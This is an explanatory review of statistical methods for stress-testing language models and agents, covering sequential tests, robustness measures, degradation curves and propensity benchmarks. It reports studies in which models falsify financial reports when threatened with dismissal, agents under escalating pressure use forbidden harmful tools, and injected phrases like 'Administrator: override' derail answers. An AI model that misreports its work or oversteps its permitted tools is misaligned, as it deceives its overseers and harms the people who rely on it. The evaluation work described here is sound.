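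The refund example has the same problem. The two runs took the same action in 78.3% of unstressed pairs and in 77.8% of pairs with one run from each condition. A chi-squared test on the action labels easily detects this shift. Comparing stressed runs with each other as well would catch the assistant that always declines, but it would not help in the refund example, because the stressed runs there match each other exactly as often as the unstressed ones do. If the tester can score the action itself, it is better to test those scores.

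### Testing while the runs come in

All the tests so far require the tester to fix the number of runs in advance. Checking the p-value after every batch and stopping when it drops below 0.05 makes a false alarm more likely, because each check is another opportunity for one. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) measured this effect in a common industry practice, repeating a z-test on the most recent scores whenever a new one arrives. The repeated test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

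*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test whose result can be checked after every batch. They designed it for a company or regulator that wants to know whether a model's behaviour has changed since its last evaluation. The earlier and current versions of the model answer the same prompt, and a scoring program gives each answer a behaviour score from 0 to 1. The test then treats the scores as the outcome of a bet that the versions differ.

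A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier batches, places the bet. It assigns each possible score a number between −½ and ½, aiming for high numbers on the old version's scores and low ones on the new version's. If the old version scores b and the new one b′, the betting score is

S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε,

where ε is the tolerance, the size of shift that the tester is willing to ignore. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by S after each prompt. The test stops and reports a shift when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false-alarm rate α of 5%.

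For the refund assistant, let b be the score of an unstressed run and b′ that of a stressed run. Suppose ε is 0 and the network assigns 0.2 to keeping the rule and −0.2 to breaking it. The bettor's wealth is multiplied by 1.4 if only the stressed run breaks the rule, by 0.6 if only the unstressed run does, and by 1 if the two agree. If stress has no effect, the first two results are equally likely and the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance of the wealth ever growing from 1 to 20 is then no more than 1 in 20, however often the tester looks.

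With violation rates of 2% and 10%, the multiplier is 1.4 in 9.8% of pairs and 0.6 in 1.8%. The wealth grows by about 2.4% per pair and typically reaches 20 after about 126 pairs. With a tolerance of 0.02, dividing by e^ε cancels most of that growth, and the wealth would take about 790 pairs to reach 20 with the same bets.

Richter and colleagues measure the tolerance on its own scale, which they call neural net distance. This is the largest difference in average score that a network of the permitted kind can produce between the two versions. Because φ stays between −½ and ½, this distance cannot exceed the total variation distance.

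The team tested three small open models, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned each one to remove its safety training, saved ten versions along the way and scored all the models' answers for toxicity. With a tolerance of 0 and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected a difference in almost 80% of attempts even for the Llama versions closest to the original. When they compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

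They also compared their test with repeated Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, a standard way of comparing two sets of numbers. The repeated tests gave false alarms in 8.3% of attempts for both Llama and Gemma, and in none for Mistral. The betting test gave false alarms in 4.2% of attempts for Llama and none for the other two. With 24 attempts per model, the repeated tests gave four false alarms in total and the betting test gave one. These counts are small, so Li's result is much stronger evidence for the danger of repeated testing.

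Richter and colleagues set the tolerance to the distance caused by a change they considered harmless. Running Llama with different sampling settings, including a temperature of 1.2 instead of 0.7, gave a distance of 0.0038. At that tolerance, the test detected all five versions of Llama that they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as translation and writing code. The test detected each version less often as they raised the tolerance towards that version's actual distance from the original. At two settings where the tolerance exceeded the estimated distance, the test reported a shift in 3 of 24 attempts. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, three or more false alarms would occur about 12% of the time, so this result is little evidence against the guarantee.

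### From model versions to stress conditions

This test needs several changes to compare stressed with unstressed runs. The tester gives one model each request twice, with and without the stress, and uses the same scoring method for both. If the scorer is itself a language model that reads the whole conversation, a threat in the prompt could change its judgement even when the assistant's behaviour is the same. Hiding the stress from the scorer avoids this, but it works only when the stress doesn't change which action is right.

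The order of the conditions matters because the test can stop early. If the first 150 pairs all involve threats and the test stops there because the wealth has reached 20, the tester has no data on six-hour waits or failed look-ups. Drawing a new condition at random for each pair makes the result apply to the whole stress distribution. The test can still miss changes that cancel out between requests, because it compares the overall distributions of scores.

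An alarm doesn't measure the size or direction of the shift. Estimates of the violation rate from the runs up to the alarm tend to be too high, because the test stops sooner when violations happen to be frequent early on. A tester who needs the violation rate should collect a fixed number of new runs after the alarm.

Choosing the tolerance takes the most thought. A model update is often supposed to leave behaviour unchanged, so any shift is worth detecting. A stress condition, however, always changes the prompt, and almost any such change can affect a language model's behaviour slightly. With a tolerance of 0 and enough runs, the test would eventually report a shift for most stress conditions. It would be more useful to test whether the threat has a larger effect than harmless text of the same length.

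*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this comparison can change a conclusion. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, but paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%, so the first figure is little evidence of sensitivity to gender in particular.

They then reanalysed a study in which changing the patient's gender or the writing style in 100 patient descriptions appeared to affect the advice of two Llama models. Each model answered three questions about treatment. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the effect was larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt. In 12 of those 14, it was not significantly larger than the effect of a paraphrase that changed a similar share of the words. Matching the amount of change mattered because paraphrases that altered 60%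 of the text changed about twice as many answers as those that altered 5%.

For the refund assistant, the tester could compare the threat with an equally long sentence about the weather, because a significant difference between the threat and no added text shows only that the added text had some effect. With 100 patient descriptions, Yang and colleagues could have missed modest effects, and a paraphrase that accidentally changed the meaning would have made real effects harder to find. Their result shows that the original evidence was too weak, but gender may still have some influence.

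### Testing many conditions at once

If 20 stress conditions have no effect and the tests are independent, a tester who checks each at the 5% level has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The refund result, with a p-value of about 0.005, would be significant as a single test but not as one of 20.

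Rauba and colleagues recommend this correction, but the significance levels in their role experiment don't appear to include it. They tested eight roles on nine models, and 18 of the 72 results had p-values below 0.05. Chance alone would produce about four, so many of the effects are probably real. The corrected threshold would be about 0.0007, and at most two results could meet it, both for "comedian". Yang and colleagues applied a correction within groups of 12 tests, and 5 of their 120 comparisons with paraphrases remained significant. All five were on the smaller Llama model and involved the same edit, which added expressive words such as "really".

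With the correction, the tester will miss more shifts unless they do more runs. To keep an 80% chance of finding a given shift while testing 20 conditions, they need about 1.9 times as many runs of each condition, by the usual formula.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported shifts, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/m, and reports it and everything before it. Suppose the four smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.003, 0.005 and 0.009, and the rest are above 0.05. The limits for those four are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01, so the procedure reports all four, whereas Bonferroni would report only the first. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for conditions that deserve a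 closer look, but Bonferroni is safer for a claim that one particular threat makes an assistant break the rules.

Neither correction helps if the tester uses the same runs to find a pattern and to test it. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a search that avoids this. A language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and proposes a difference between them. The researchers test each proposal on prompts that weren't used to generate it, then apply Benjamini–Hochberg to all the proposals.

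Some testers choose each new case based on the results of previous ones. Ordinary p-values are not valid for this kind of testing, but e-values, a family of statistics that includes the wealth in a betting test, can be. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) proposes using e-values for such audits.

### When a test finds no shift

A large p-value can mean that stress has no effect or that the tester did too few runs. With 100 runs of each kind, a chi-squared test has about an 84% chance of detecting the refund shift, a fivefold rise in improper refunds, at the 5% level. With 30 of each, the chance is only about a third by the usual approximation.

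Evidence of stability requires an equivalence test, which assumes that the difference is at least as large as some margin unless the data rule that out. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives a simple method in which the tester chooses the largest difference that would not matter before seeing the data, then checks whether the whole 95% confidence interval lies within that margin. Suppose the shop can accept a change of up to two percentage points in the violation rate. If the assistant breaks the rule in 2 of 100 runs both with and without stress, the interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +5 points, which is too wide. With 20 violations in 1,000 runs of each kind, it runs from −1.2 to +1.2, and the shop can conclude that stress makes no important difference to that rate. If only a rise would matter, the tester needs to check only the upper end of the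 interval.

Richter and colleagues' test starts from the assumption that the shift is within the tolerance, so it is not an equivalence test. In one experiment they compared Llama 3 70B with Aya 23 35B, a multilingual model, on translation. Aya's average score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, was 0.123, more than 50% higher than Llama's 0.079. The test still detected no shift beyond the tolerance in ten attempts with up to 600 prompts each. The team had set the tolerance at 0.0604, the effect of adding worked examples to Llama's prompt, which had raised Llama's BLEU score to 0.121. Aya's lead over Llama was about the same size as that gain, so the test was unlikely to detect a shift beyond the tolerance, and its failure to do so does not show that the two models translate equally well.

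A shift can also be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, allowed a margin of 10 percentage points between the two languages. For four models, a paired test found significant differences of up to 4.8 points, but all four passed the equivalence test.

A tester can report the smallest margin that the data support instead of choosing one, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. This margin is the size of the estimated difference plus 1.645 standard errors, or about one percentage point for the 1,000 refund runs. Readers can then decide whether it is small enough. Choosing a convenient margin after seeing the data and presenting it as planned is not legitimate, although *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops methods that allow for late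 choices.

The right equivalence margin depends on the behaviour. Ten points may be reasonable for puzzle scores, but it would be too wide for the refund rule, because with enough runs a rise in violations from 2% to 10% would pass as equivalent.

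## Measures of robustness across perturbations and stress levels

A tester who runs a refund assistant under 20 stress conditions gets 20 scores and needs a way to compare them with another model's 20. Researchers usually call the resulting measure robustness, but they use the word to mean either how little a model's behaviour changes across conditions or how little it worsens. A robustness figure is hard to use without knowing which one it measures.

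### Five summaries of the same scores

Suppose three models handle the same 100 refund requests, once without stress and once under each of 20 stress conditions. A model's score for a condition is the percentage of requests it handles correctly. Model A scores 95 without stress, 93 under 18 conditions, 70 when the order look-up fails and 50 when the customer threatens to complain. Model B also scores 95 without stress, then 88 under ten conditions and 82 under the other ten. Model C pays every refund, which is correct for only 20 of the requests.

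| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without stress | 95 | 95 | 20 |
| Average drop under stress | 5.3 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation across conditions | 10.4 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Worst case | 50 | 82 | 20 |
| Mean of the worst tenth | 60 | 82 | 20 |
| Answer consistency | 48% | 31% | 100% |

The average drop is the unstressed score minus the mean of the 20 stressed scores. The worst tenth of the 20 conditions means the two with the lowest scores. Answer consistency is the percentage of requests on which the model took the same action under all 20 conditions. The scores alone are not enough to calculate this percentage, so its values for A and B are further assumptions.

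Model A does better on average drop and consistency, while model B does better on the other three measures. B makes mistakes on different requests under different conditions, but its scores hardly vary because the gains and losses cancel out, so the standard deviation doesn't capture the change. As in the earlier comparison of two models, the better choice depends on how common threats are.

Model C has the best possible average drop, standard deviation and consistency, although it gets 80 requests in 100 wrong. A model can do well on these three measures by being consistently wrong, so they should be reported with the score. Dividing the drop by the unstressed score doesn't solve this, and it adds a choice between absolute and relative drops. A fall from 90 to 70 and one from 40 to 20 are both 20 points, but the first is a 22% loss and the second a 50% loss.

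Some of the spread in scores is always noise. If a model had a true score of 85 under every condition and made its mistakes at random, its scores on 100 requests would have a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, so B's standard deviation of 3.0 is no evidence that the conditions affect it differently. The lowest of 20 such scores would average about 78. The worst score also tends to fall as the tester adds conditions, as Sclar and colleagues found with prompt formats. The mean of the worst tenth of scores, which banks call expected shortfall, stabilises as conditions are added, though with 20 conditions it is the average of only two scores. If some conditions are more likely than others, the worst tenth should consist of the lowest-scoring conditions that together make up a tenth of the probability in the stress distribution, even if they are not a tenth of the list.

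### Succeeding every time

The refund assistant in the earlier example kept the rule in 90% of runs when the customer threatened to complain. The chance that it keeps the rule with eight such customers in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The agent benchmark τ-bench introduced this measure as pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. It suits a programmer who can pick the best of several attempts, but not a shop that has to honour every decision.

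The 43% assumes that every task is equally hard. If success rates differ between tasks, the average of their eighth powers is higher than the eighth power of their average:

| Success rates, all averaging 90% | Eight successes in a row |
|---|---|
| Every task 90% | 43% |
| Half the tasks 100%, half 80% | 58% |
| Nine tasks in ten 100%, one in ten 0% | 90% |

In the last row repetition costs nothing, because the failures are always on the same tasks.

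If a task succeeds in 9 of 10 runs, estimating pass^8 by raising 0.9 to the eighth power gives a value that is too high on average. The unbiased estimate is the share of all possible sets of eight runs that contain no failure. Only a fifth of those sets leave out the one failed run, so the estimate is 20%. An estimate from ten runs of a single task is very rough, so pass^k is useful only when averaged over many tasks.

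### Repetition, rewording and tool faults

Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, combines repetition with two other difficulties that an agent meets in use. The benchmark's tasks include booking a flight and processing a return. A program checks the final state of the database, such as whether the cheapest flight is confirmed in Bob's name, so an agent can succeed by any route. The result is a success rate R(k, ε, λ) that depends on three settings:

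- k is the number of attempts that must all succeed.
- ε is the amount of rewording. Level 0.1 changes synonyms, date formats and the order of requirements, and level 0.2 adds irrelevant details, corrections and paraphrases.
- λ controls how often tools fail. At level 0.2, about 17.5% of tool calls time out, hit a usage limit or return data that is incomplete, out of date or in the wrong format.

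These axes suit the refund assistant because it has to handle many customers, varied wording and failed look-ups. Measuring them together can also reveal combinations of difficulties that are worse than either one alone.

In a small experiment, Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 tasks, with two attempts at each, three levels of rewording and two levels of tool faults. Each model ran both as a ReAct agent, which alternates reasoning with tool calls, and as a Reflexion agent, which also reviews its failures. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% at the highest level of rewording, and GPT-4o's fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. Each model had 160 runs at each level of rewording, so Gemini's drop amounts to 14 extra failures. Each task had eight of those runs, so two tasks that began to fail every time could account for all 14.

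The results provide little evidence about how consistently agents succeed when a task is repeated. The abstract gives 96.9% as the single-run success rate, while a chart labels it as the rate at which both attempts succeed. It must be the single-run rate, because it matches 155 of 160 runs, and no whole number of successes among 80 pairs gives 96.9%. Gupta cites earlier results on τ-bench, where some agents succeeded in 60% of single attempts but only 25% of the time when several attempts all had to succeed. The new results show no drop that large. The lowest success rate, with both rewording and faults, is 84%, although Gupta writes that single-run rates overstate reliability by 20% to 40%.

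The evidence on tool faults is weaker still. Gupta reports that faults lowered ReAct's success rate by 7.5 points and Reflexion's by 10. Another table lists the same drops for rewording, so one pair may be mislabelled. In a separate experiment with 80 runs per type of fault, agents succeeded in 79 runs with timeouts, 78 with incomplete data, 77 with a mixture and 75 with usage limits. Gupta concludes that usage limits do the most damage, but a gap as large as the one between 79 and 75 would arise by chance about a fifth of the time. Gupta's results support the conclusion that rewording lowered success on these tasks by several points, but they don't establish which faults do more damage or which agent design is worse.

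### Degradation curves

Testing at two or three levels of stress can show that performance falls, but not in detail how it changes as stress increases. A degradation curve plots a score against the amount of stress, showing how much stress a model tolerates before the score drops below a chosen standard. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) measured such a curve, using the number of instructions a model has to follow at once as the amount of stress.

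Adding instructions usually makes the task harder in other ways. Kutomanov describes an earlier experiment in which two models were told to keep lines of code under 80 characters. They did so in 97% and 99% of cases when that was the only style rule, but in 2% and 20% when there were five other rules. The rules all constrained the same code, so the drop could reflect either a limit on how many instructions the models could follow or the difficulty of satisfying these six together.

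To remove this ambiguity, Kutomanov used instructions that cannot conflict. The model receives a list of rules such as "lake -> stone" and a text of random nouns, and has to replace every "lake" with "stone" while leaving the other words alone. Every word and its replacement is a single token. A program computes the right answer, and each occurrence of a listed word counts as one trial, with a known position in the text and in the list of rules. If the answer is too garbled for the program to match it to the text, the unmatched replacements count as failures. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, answered 2,958 requests at temperature 0, with 1 to 256 rules and 20 to 10,240 words, which gave 642,430 trials.

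The analysis works in logits. The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and 2.94 at 95%. The model's logit starts at some level under the smallest load, and each kind of added load subtracts from it. The instruction capacity is the number of rules at which the share of correct replacements falls to a chosen standard. Suppose the standard is 95%, a model starts at a logit of 8, or 99.97%, with one rule, and each further rule subtracts 0.14. The model reaches the standard after (8 − 2.94)/0.14, or about 36, further rules, so its capacity is about 37. The real calculation also lets the amount subtracted vary from rule to rule, allows some requests to be harder than others, and gives the capacity an error margin.

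GPT-4o mini's capacity at the 95% standard was 37 to 38 rules, but only 18 to 19 when every word in the text had a rule. Text length made no measurable difference up to about 320 words, beyond which performance fell as texts got longer. Within a long answer, accuracy held steady up to a certain point, after which each doubling of a word's position divided the odds of a correct replacement by about 14.

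An ordinary prompt cannot safely hold as many instructions as the capacity, because the capacity assumes that every other load is at its smallest. The fitted curves describe that state, but no real test with 37 rules can quite reach it. In one comparison with only eight rules, the model got about half the replacements right when the text used eight different words, all of which had to change, and nearly all of them right when it used 64. Even at the 95% standard, an answer with 37 independent replacements would be completely correct only 15% of the time. Kutomanov's review of earlier work includes a real example of this effect, in which GPT-4o followed each of ten formatting instructions 85% of the time on average but all ten only 21% of the time, close to the 0.85¹⁰ = 20% expected if the instructions were independent.

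How a model's performance declines can matter as much as its capacity. Kutomanov also describes IFScale, a test in which 20 models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. Some models, such as o3, were almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then deteriorated quickly. GPT-4.1's accuracy declined linearly, and GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy early. Measuring only at 100 words would not have been enough to predict any of these models' scores at 300.

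### Collapse points

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) applied seven kinds of stress, each at five levels, to 100 school arithmetic problems. A language model wrote the altered problems, and automatic checks rejected about a fifth of them, leaving 4,473. The checks also measured the strength of each change and used it to assign the stress level, regardless of the intended level. Six kinds of stress leave the right answer unchanged, while the seventh makes the problem unanswerable, so the model being tested should decline or point out the fault.

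Golsefid reports three measures. Accuracy is the average score. Stability is a weighted average in which each altered problem counts in proportion to the share of its text that changed. If a model gets two problems right after changes of 10% and two wrong after changes of 40%, its accuracy is 50% but its stability is 0.2/1.0, or 20%. The collapse point is the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's accuracy on the original problems. These are the collapse points, with a dash where accuracy never fell that far:

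| Kind of stress | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | – | – | – | – |
| Typing errors and noise | – | – | – | 2 |
| Formatting | – | – | – | – |
| Irrelevant sentences | – | – | 1 | – |
| Padding | – | – | 3 | – |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Unanswerable problems | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The two stronger models handled every change to wording, format and context, but all four models had trouble with added instructions such as "ignore" or "Administrator: override". Overall accuracy doesn't show these differences. Its sharp fall at level 5, from 98% on the original problems to 65% for o4-mini, is also misleading. The fall occurs mainly because level 5 includes problems with an impossible premise, which three of the models detected only 7% to 8% of the time. Each of the five levels of unanswerable problem has a different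 fault, such as missing information at level 1 and an invented entity at level 4, so the fall isn't a response to more of the same stress.

Measuring each model against its own starting accuracy also skews the comparison in the last row. Phi-4-mini solved 72% of the original problems and counts as collapsed below 58%, while o4-mini solved 98% and counts as collapsed below 78%. Recognising 65% of unanswerable problems would therefore be a collapse for o4-mini but not for Phi-4-mini, so the smaller model's collapse point comes later partly because it is worse at arithmetic.

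Collapse points are also sensitive to chance, because a single score below the threshold is enough to produce one. There were about 120 problems with conflicting instructions at each level. If GPT-4o mini's true accuracy were 75% at all five levels, just above its threshold of 71.4%, at least one measured score would fall below the threshold about 60% of the time. It would be safer to fit a curve through all the levels and report the uncertainty of the point where it crosses the threshold, as Kutomanov does. The curve would also show whether accuracy recovers at higher levels, which a collapse point leaves out.

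### Whether levels are comparable

Stress levels can be used to compare models, which receive the same problems at each level, but not to compare kinds of stress, because the levels are defined differently for each kind. For five kinds of stress, Golsefid sets the level by the share of characters that changed, with different cut-offs for each kind. For conflicting instructions, the level depends on how forceful the wording is. The table of collapse points therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o mini tolerates more padding than conflict, even though it collapses at level 3 of padding and level 2 of conflict.

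A single scale for all perturbations wouldn't help if it measured the wrong thing. By Golsefid's formula, adding a 60-character threat to a 200-character refund request changes 13% of the text, while adding 400 characters about the weather changes 50%. The text about the weather would count as nearly four times as much stress and carry more weight in the stability score, although the threat is much more likely to produce an improper refund. Gupta's two scales have a similar problem. The fault level has a clear meaning, since it sets the probability that a tool call fails, but the rewording level is a sum of weights that the designer chose, so a total score that averages over both depends on those weights.

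Injected surprisal is an unusual stress scale because it measures a disturbance using the model's own token probabilities. In *Decoding-Level Taboo* (Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2026), the decoder blocks the model's preferred token at the start of each new word, forcing a less likely one. The injected surprisal is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities. If a refund assistant gave "look up order" a probability of 0.637 and "escalate" 0.202, blocking the look-up would inject log₂(0.637/0.202), or 1.7 bits. If the probabilities were 0.98 and 0.01, the same block would inject 6.6 bits, so blocking one token disturbs a model with strong preferences much more. *Decoding-Level Taboo* reports that the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B still solved 90% of the arithmetic problems it had solved normally, against 25% for the base version, even though each block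 injected more bits into the tuned model. Llama 3.1 8B gained almost no robustness from the same kind of training. The scale doesn't account for the function of a blocked word. On programming tasks, where a blocked keyword has no synonym, almost every answer failed.

For an operator, how often a condition occurs may be a more useful common scale. A shop could set level 3 of each kind of stress at the severity that one request in 100 reaches. Out of 10,000 requests, that would be the hundredth-longest wait or the hundredth-most hostile message. Level 3 would then be equally rare for waits and threats. The same approach would work for grading the pressure on an agent's choices, but it requires records of real use.

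### The robustness cliff

A model that collapses suddenly under stress may pass every test just below the critical level, without giving its operator the some warning that gradual deterioration provides. In *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models*, Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026) report a sudden collapse of this kind, a "robustness cliff". They gave GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek-V3 ethical questions rewritten to include time pressure, emotional distress, moral uncertainty, deception or a conflict of interest, and added another source of pressure in each round of conversation. Programs scored the replies for toxic language, unsafe advice and refusals, and combined the results into a robustness index.

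The cliff analysis sorts cases into three groups by their robustness before stress (up to 0.4, from 0.4 to 0.7, and above 0.7) and plots each group's robustness afterwards, rather than plotting robustness against the amount of stress. The low group ends near the bottom of the scale and the high group stays near the top, but this would happen even if stress had no effect. A steeper loss in the low group would suggest that replies which start badly are more vulnerable, which would be worth knowing, but it wouldn't show that a model collapses at some level of stress.

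Jamshidi and colleagues also say that robustness drops sharply as stress increases, and they plot curves of the loss. However, the table that should give the average losses and slopes contains algebraic symbols instead of numbers, and the paper never states how many questions or rounds the experiment used. Two other tables contradict each other. Llama has the highest average robustness (0.62) and GPT-4o the lowest (0.46) in one, but GPT-4o has the highest (0.93) and Llama the lowest (0.54) in the other. The index is also doubtful because it adds points for refusing even when the question deserves an answer. The measure of drift between rounds records the size of each change but not its direction, so a model that improves accumulates as much drift as one that deteriorates. The paper is a reasonable proposal for testing models over several rounds, but it doesn't provide evidence that robustness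 drops sharply under stress.

To find a real cliff, an evaluator has to run the same requests repeatedly at many closely spaced levels of stress. Averaging across requests can still hide a cliff. Suppose ten requests each go from always right to always wrong, one at each successive level. Every request has a cliff, but the average falls in a straight line, by ten points per level. Conversely, a straight line in logits from 4 to −4 looks like a cliff when plotted as a percentage, because most of the fall from 98% to 2% happens near the middle.

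### Whether robustness follows performance

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that robustness largely comes automatically with ability, and that researchers could put less effort into measuring it separately. They use "robustness" to mean that answers stay consistent under changes that preserve the meaning.

One study tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging from judging whether a film review is positive to graduate-level science. Each question appeared in 24 configurations, combining two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, three kinds of random noise (including none) and two temperatures. A question counted as robust only if the model gave the same answer all 24 times. Across the 54 pairs of model and dataset, average accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness.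 On the film reviews, where every model scored 95% to 97%, robustness was between 81% and 94%. Accuracy and robustness were both much lower on harder datasets.

To show that this isn't just a result of high scores, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare robustness with a chance baseline. If a model is right with probability p in each configuration, the chance of being right in all 24 is p²⁴, which is about 33% to 54% for the film reviews and 0.5% for an accuracy of 80%. Every model far exceeded this baseline. But the baseline assumes that all the questions are equally hard, as does the 43% in the calculation of pass^k, and varied difficulty alone can put a model far above it. Suppose a model always answers 60 questions in 100 correctly and gets the other 40 right half the time by luck. Its accuracy is 80%, and it is consistent on at least 60% of questions, over 100 times the baseline.

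A better baseline would be 24 repeated runs of the same configuration. If a model gave the same answer in all 24 repeats for 85% of questions, and in all 24 configurations for 80%, the changes in wording and noise would account for only five percentage points. Without these repeats, the experiment can't separate sensitivity to the prompt from the effects of random sampling, which was used at both temperatures.

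The correlation itself is real, and the team gives other evidence for it. Two further measures of robustness show the same pattern. The choice of configuration also barely affected average scores, though gains and losses can cancel out in an average. The team also reanalysed ToRR, a separate benchmark of questions about tables, and found a correlation of 0.91 between performance and robustness across its ten datasets.

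However, much of the relationship comes from differences between datasets, and it sometimes doesn't hold within one, which matters to someone choosing a model for a single task. On BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss model differed by one point in accuracy, but the larger was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. With 100 questions, chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. In ToRR, the correlation across 14 models is about 0.98 on WikiTableQuestions, an easy dataset, but −0.1 on FinQA, a hard set of financial questions. Llama 3.1 8B, a real counterpart of model C, got only 4% of FinQA right but had the highest robustness, 0.63, because ToRR measures how little the score on each question varies and a score that is always zero doesn't vary. Without this model, the FinQA correlation is about 0.6.

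Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that models are already reliable on easy tasks and suitable for deployment on them. Yet between 6% and 19% of film reviews received a different label in at least one configuration, even with accuracy near 97%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong label would do. The team tested no closed models, and they limit their claim to light changes that preserve the meaning, saying that it may not extend to adversarial attacks, changes of meaning or the use of tools.

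Golsefid's results suggest the claim weakens outside those limits. GPT-4o mini solved more of the original arithmetic problems than Phi-4-mini (89% versus 72%) but was less stable when padding was added (0.65 versus 0.78). The strongest model, o4-mini, solved 98% of the originals but still answered most of the problems with an impossible premise as if nothing were wrong.

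## Choices under operational pressure

A score can fall under stress because the task becomes too hard for the model, or because the model chooses to do something else. Capability is whether a model can carry out an action when it tries. *Propensity* is the probability that a model chooses an action it is able to take, under stated conditions. Suppose the refund assistant's payment tool will pay out on any order. The assistant could then issue late refunds even before the customer's threat, and the threat only changed how often it did so, from 2% of runs to 10%.

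An assistant with no payment tool breaks the refund rule in 0% of runs, and so does one that has the tool and always declines. A tester has to give both assistants the tool to find out whether their propensities differ. Propensity also depends on the conditions, since the 2% and the 10% are both propensities of the same model.

### Why pressure changes choices

A deadline, a shortage or a threat reaches the model as text and changes its token probabilities, while its weights and tools can stay the same. Without the threat, the refund assistant asked an employee five times as often as it paid, and the threat reversed that ratio. If each action were a single token at temperature 1, the threat would have changed the gap between the two tokens' scores by ln 25, or about 3.2.

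Some kinds of pressure change what a model can do. If a shortage leaves an agent with one tool call and the rules require two checks, the agent can't finish the task within the rules, but it can still decline or ask for help. The tester should make sure that at least one permitted action remains possible and state which one.

A tester can rule out a lack of ability by checking the same skill when the model has little reason to misuse it. *Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) had four models manage the accounts of a simulated company, five times each. The system prompt said that consecutive losses would lead to the model's dismissal, and the set-up made clear that its work might not be fully monitored. The company made a profit in the first two years and a loss in the next three. All 40 reports on the profitable years were accurate. Of the 60 reports on the loss-making years,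 31 stated a false profit: 7 of 20 in the first year of losses, 10 in the second and 14 in the third. The other 29 were accurate, so arithmetic errors don't explain the false ones.

The cause is less clear. The threat of dismissal applied every year, so comparing good years with bad ones doesn't isolate its effect. Repeating the experiment with the same losses but no threat would show how often the models invent profits simply because a loss looks bad. The increase over the three years might reflect the growing risk of dismissal, or models that faked one report may have kept the next one consistent with it.

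### PropensityBench

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 979 scenarios from four high-risk fields, each under six kinds of pressure. In each scenario, an agent has a job, a task and simulated tools. One tool completes the task safely, but only after the agent has gathered some information. Another completes it immediately but is forbidden, and the system prompt names it and describes the harm it would do. Because the tools are simulated, a model can choose the harmful action without having the skill to carry it out.

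A run has up to 13 rounds of 12 turns each:

1. In the opening round, the agent receives only the task. The safe tool always returns an error, and the error message says that the fault is in the system behind the tool.
2. Each of the next 12 rounds begins with a pressure message. The messages become more severe, for example by moving a deadline from over six months away to under an hour. The senders also become more senior, from automated systems up to board members.
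3. If the agent gives up during a round, the next message arrives anyway. The run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or gets through all the rounds.

The six kinds of pressure are deadlines, financial losses, scarce resources, threats to the agent's continued operation, offers of more power, and reduced oversight. The score is the percentage of scenarios in which the agent uses the forbidden tool at any point. These are some of the results:

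| Model | Before any pressure message | By the end of the run | By the end, with a harmless tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

When asked directly, the models said in over 99% of scenarios that they were not allowed to use the forbidden tool. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that pressure sharply erodes safe behaviour, and that general ability has little to do with it. The second conclusion is based on a correlation of about 0.10 between the models' safety and their rankings on a chatbot leaderboard. With only 12 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship in either direction is possible.

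### Repeated opportunities

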